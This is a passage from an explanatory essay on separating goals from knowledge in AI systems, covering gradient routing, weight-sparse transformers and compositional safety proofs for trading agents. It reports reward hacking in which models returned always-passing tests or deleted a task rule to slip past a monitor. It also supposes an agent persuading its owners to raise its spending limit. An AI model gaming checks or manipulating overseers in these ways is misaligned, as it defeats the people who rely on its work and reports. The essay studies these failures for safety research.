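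A leak of 0.7% is an average over a lot of text, so it could still include one rare phrase that reverses a goal, like the one in the discussion of weak links. In Roland and colleagues' main experiment, the core of the model also learned from about half the batches on each sensitive subject, so by design some information could cross the boundary. The evidence that little did comes from tests of the finished model.

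### Confining a bad habit

The experiments by Ward and colleagues come closest to studying a goal property in a language model. They concern reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. In the main task, a model had to reach a target number using a list of integers, and return both its solution and the test that checks it. The model could cheat by returning a test that always passes. A monitor caught this but missed other tricks, such as deleting the rule that each integer may be used only once.

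When Ward and colleagues penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, an 8-billion-weight model stopped cheating that way and instead deleted the rule in about 26% of its attempts. They then tried routing, in which attempts flagged by the monitor kept their reward but updated only the neurons due for deletion. By the end of training, the model used the always-passing test in up to 38% of attempts. Deleting those neurons cut cheating of every kind to nearly zero, and the model then solved about 16 percentage points more of the problems than it had before training.

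This may have worked because the model was already earning its reward with the trick the monitor could see, so training put little pressure on it to find the others. Ward and colleagues note that the method can fail if the model cheats so consistently that it never practises the real task, if it learns useful skills in the neurons that are later deleted, or if what those neurons learn doesn't cover the kinds of cheating that the monitor misses. Their evidence for absorption is weak.

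They also trained a model with 32 billion weights on records of other models' programming work, half of which contained cheating. When a prompt told the resulting model to cheat, it did so on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for the model before this training. That result comes from a single training run.

### Networks with few connections

Gradient routing controls where a network learns, but leaves the network's connections as dense as before. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of the connections by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They kept fewer weights as training went on, and in their sparsest models about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

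For each of 20 small Python tasks, researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with the rest of the model frozen at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. In one circuit, a neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string. Deleting the circuits badly damaged performance on their tasks.

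Understanding a circuit can reveal failures that no test has found. Gao and colleagues studied a circuit that measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the text so far. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal, and the model did close such lists wrongly. Very long lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability.

But a small circuit isn't necessarily a module. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Having few connections per neuron also doesn't make a network easy to verify in the worst case, as the hardness results for ReLU networks showed.

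The method used to extract a circuit can also mislead researchers. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments and then searched for a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". The search found a circuit of only about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. On a real task, choosing between "him" and "her", many of the extracted circuits failed almost completely on a kind of sentence that the full model got right 81% of the time. These results are evidence against the search method rather than against sparse training.

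In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing tasks. They deleted one weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. The rules passed for 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights they sampled in two sparse models, and for 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Sparse training evidently helps, but most of the sampled weights in the sparse models still had no short rule that passed the test.

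Sparse models need far more computation than gradient routing. They take 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match leading models. They suggest training a sparse model to imitate a leading model on one narrow but important range of tasks, such as those involving deception or goal-seeking. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's 2025 post about the work, pointed out that the circuitry for high-level goals presumably involves far more than a few neurons and attention channels.

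### Why goals and knowledge mix

A network that keeps its goals apart from its knowledge gives up some efficiency. It has to search for a good plan every time it acts, whereas training can turn the results of many such searches into quick habits that suit one goal. A world model can also save computation by ignoring distinctions that don't matter to that goal. Both shortcuts put information about the goal outside the goal module.

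This can happen even when engineers build separate modules but train them together. Suppose an agent scores companies by their emissions. The goal module multiplies a company's emissions by a, the planner multiplies them by b, and the agent adds the results. Training the agent to avoid emissions might produce a + b = −1, but any a and b with that sum give the same behaviour. If a = −0.2 and b = −0.8, the module labelled "goal" is responsible for only a fifth of the preference. An engineer who reversed the sign of a would still have an agent that avoids emissions, because the total would be −0.6.

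Developers could respond with gradient routing. If b starts at zero and they block every update to it from examples about emissions, the system has to rely on a alone. The table suggests that the drawbacks of this kind of separation can be small enough to accept. However, the planner still needs training data, and if the profitable companies in that data also tend to have low emissions, b will become negative anyway. Roland and colleagues acknowledge this problem for knowledge, writing that there may be no method that can separate capabilities that overlap heavily.

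Developers may not need to separate everything, since removing a tendency to cheat requires less separation than putting all of a model's motivations in one module. Deleting neurons also simplifies the problem, because they can no longer interact with the rest of the network, however strong the links were. Developers would still have to show that the rest of the network cannot produce the same behaviour.

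### Testing a boundary after training

One test, based on the digit experiment, is to train a new decoder on everything outside the module and see whether it can recover information that should be only inside it. If the decoder fails, that is limited evidence that the information is confined to the module, since a better decoder might succeed.

Retraining also tests whether knowledge has been removed. Shilov and colleagues deleted the biology part of their model, then retrained the model on biology. The model needed 350 steps to catch up with an ordinary model, as did a model whose training data had contained no articles on biology or closely related subjects. A model that had learned biology and then been trained to suppress it needed only 50 steps, so most of its biology knowledge must still have been there.

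The most direct test of a goal module would be a swap. Developers would train one module to seek profit and another to seek low emissions, then exchange them between otherwise identical agents. If the boundary holds, each agent's aims should change with its module while its skill at trading stays the same. In the example above, the swap would expose the preference hidden in b. The test should include situations chosen to make the boundary fail, since it might hold only on ordinary inputs.

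Developers would have to repeat these tests after every round of training. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the later training that turns a language model into an assistant would strengthen or weaken the separation, and they describe their work as preliminary and not yet applied to Anthropic's production models. Even if every test succeeded, the results would only be evidence from samples, because a proof would have to establish a limit, for every input, on what the rest of the network can do without the module.

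### Proving what the surrounding system permits

Engineers can avoid that problem by proving properties of the system around the network. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) gives a method for systems arranged as a tree, in which each parent component coordinates its children. Every component has a condition its state must always satisfy and rules for which changes it may agree to. The parent adds conditions on its children's joint state and decides what each child may do alone.

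Suppose a fund has $100 million and two trading agents, A and B, with spending limits of $60 million and $40 million. The children's specifications state that:

- an agent never spends more than its limit
- an agent agrees to a new limit only if it has not already spent more than that.

The parent lets either agent trade alone as long as neither limit changes. It lets the limits change only if both agents agree and the new limits add up to $100 million.

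The parent has to ensure that the fund never spends more than $100 million. Trading does not change the children's limits, and any change to the limits preserves their total. Since neither child exceeds its limit, together they cannot exceed $100 million. This proof uses nothing about the children except their specifications, so it would still hold if they interacted strongly, for example by bidding against each other for the same shares.

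In Gopinath's protocol, each component keeps a tentative state beside its committed one, and a proposed change takes effect only after passing every check. Suppose A requests a limit of $70 million, which would leave B with $30 million. If B has already spent $35 million, it rejects the change and the limits stay where they were.

The whole fund can then serve as one component of a larger firm, whose proof relies only on the fund never spending more than $100 million. Gopinath proves that this works for trees of any depth, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem. If every component at the bottom meets its specification, and every parent's conditions still hold after joint changes and after anything its children do alone, then the whole system meets the top-level specification. Like the assume-guarantee rule, the theorem sets no limit on how strongly the components interact.

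An agent can meet its specification even if nobody can verify the network inside it. Like the outside counter that guarantees halting, a short program between the network and the bank could block any purchase above the limit, whatever the network's goals. Engineers would then have to verify only that the program is correct and that the agent cannot alter it or spend money another way.

A system that refused every request would satisfy any list of prohibitions, so Gopinath also requires a list of behaviours that the system must be able to carry out. Designers have to establish separately that a particular system can carry them out, because his theorem does not show this. The distributed proof checking in his subtitle is still a proposal. Copies of Lean on different machines would check one another's steps as a system runs. Building this would require a proof that the real software, and its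 effects on the outside world, match the mathematical model.

Such proofs limit what a system does but do not show what goals the network inside it is pursuing. The fund's specification allows the agents to spend all $100 million on coal shares. An agent could also stay within its limit while persuading the fund's owners to raise it, because the specification covers only payments, not conversations. Gopinath writes that a certificate covers only the properties in the specification, and that people and institutions must still choose those properties.

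The owners would also learn little about an agent's goals from seeing it stay within the limits for years. If the program blocks every purchase over the limit, an agent whose goal is to protect the owners' money and one whose goal is to gamble it will both stay within the limit. The owners would have to know which kind of agent they had before they could safely remove the program.
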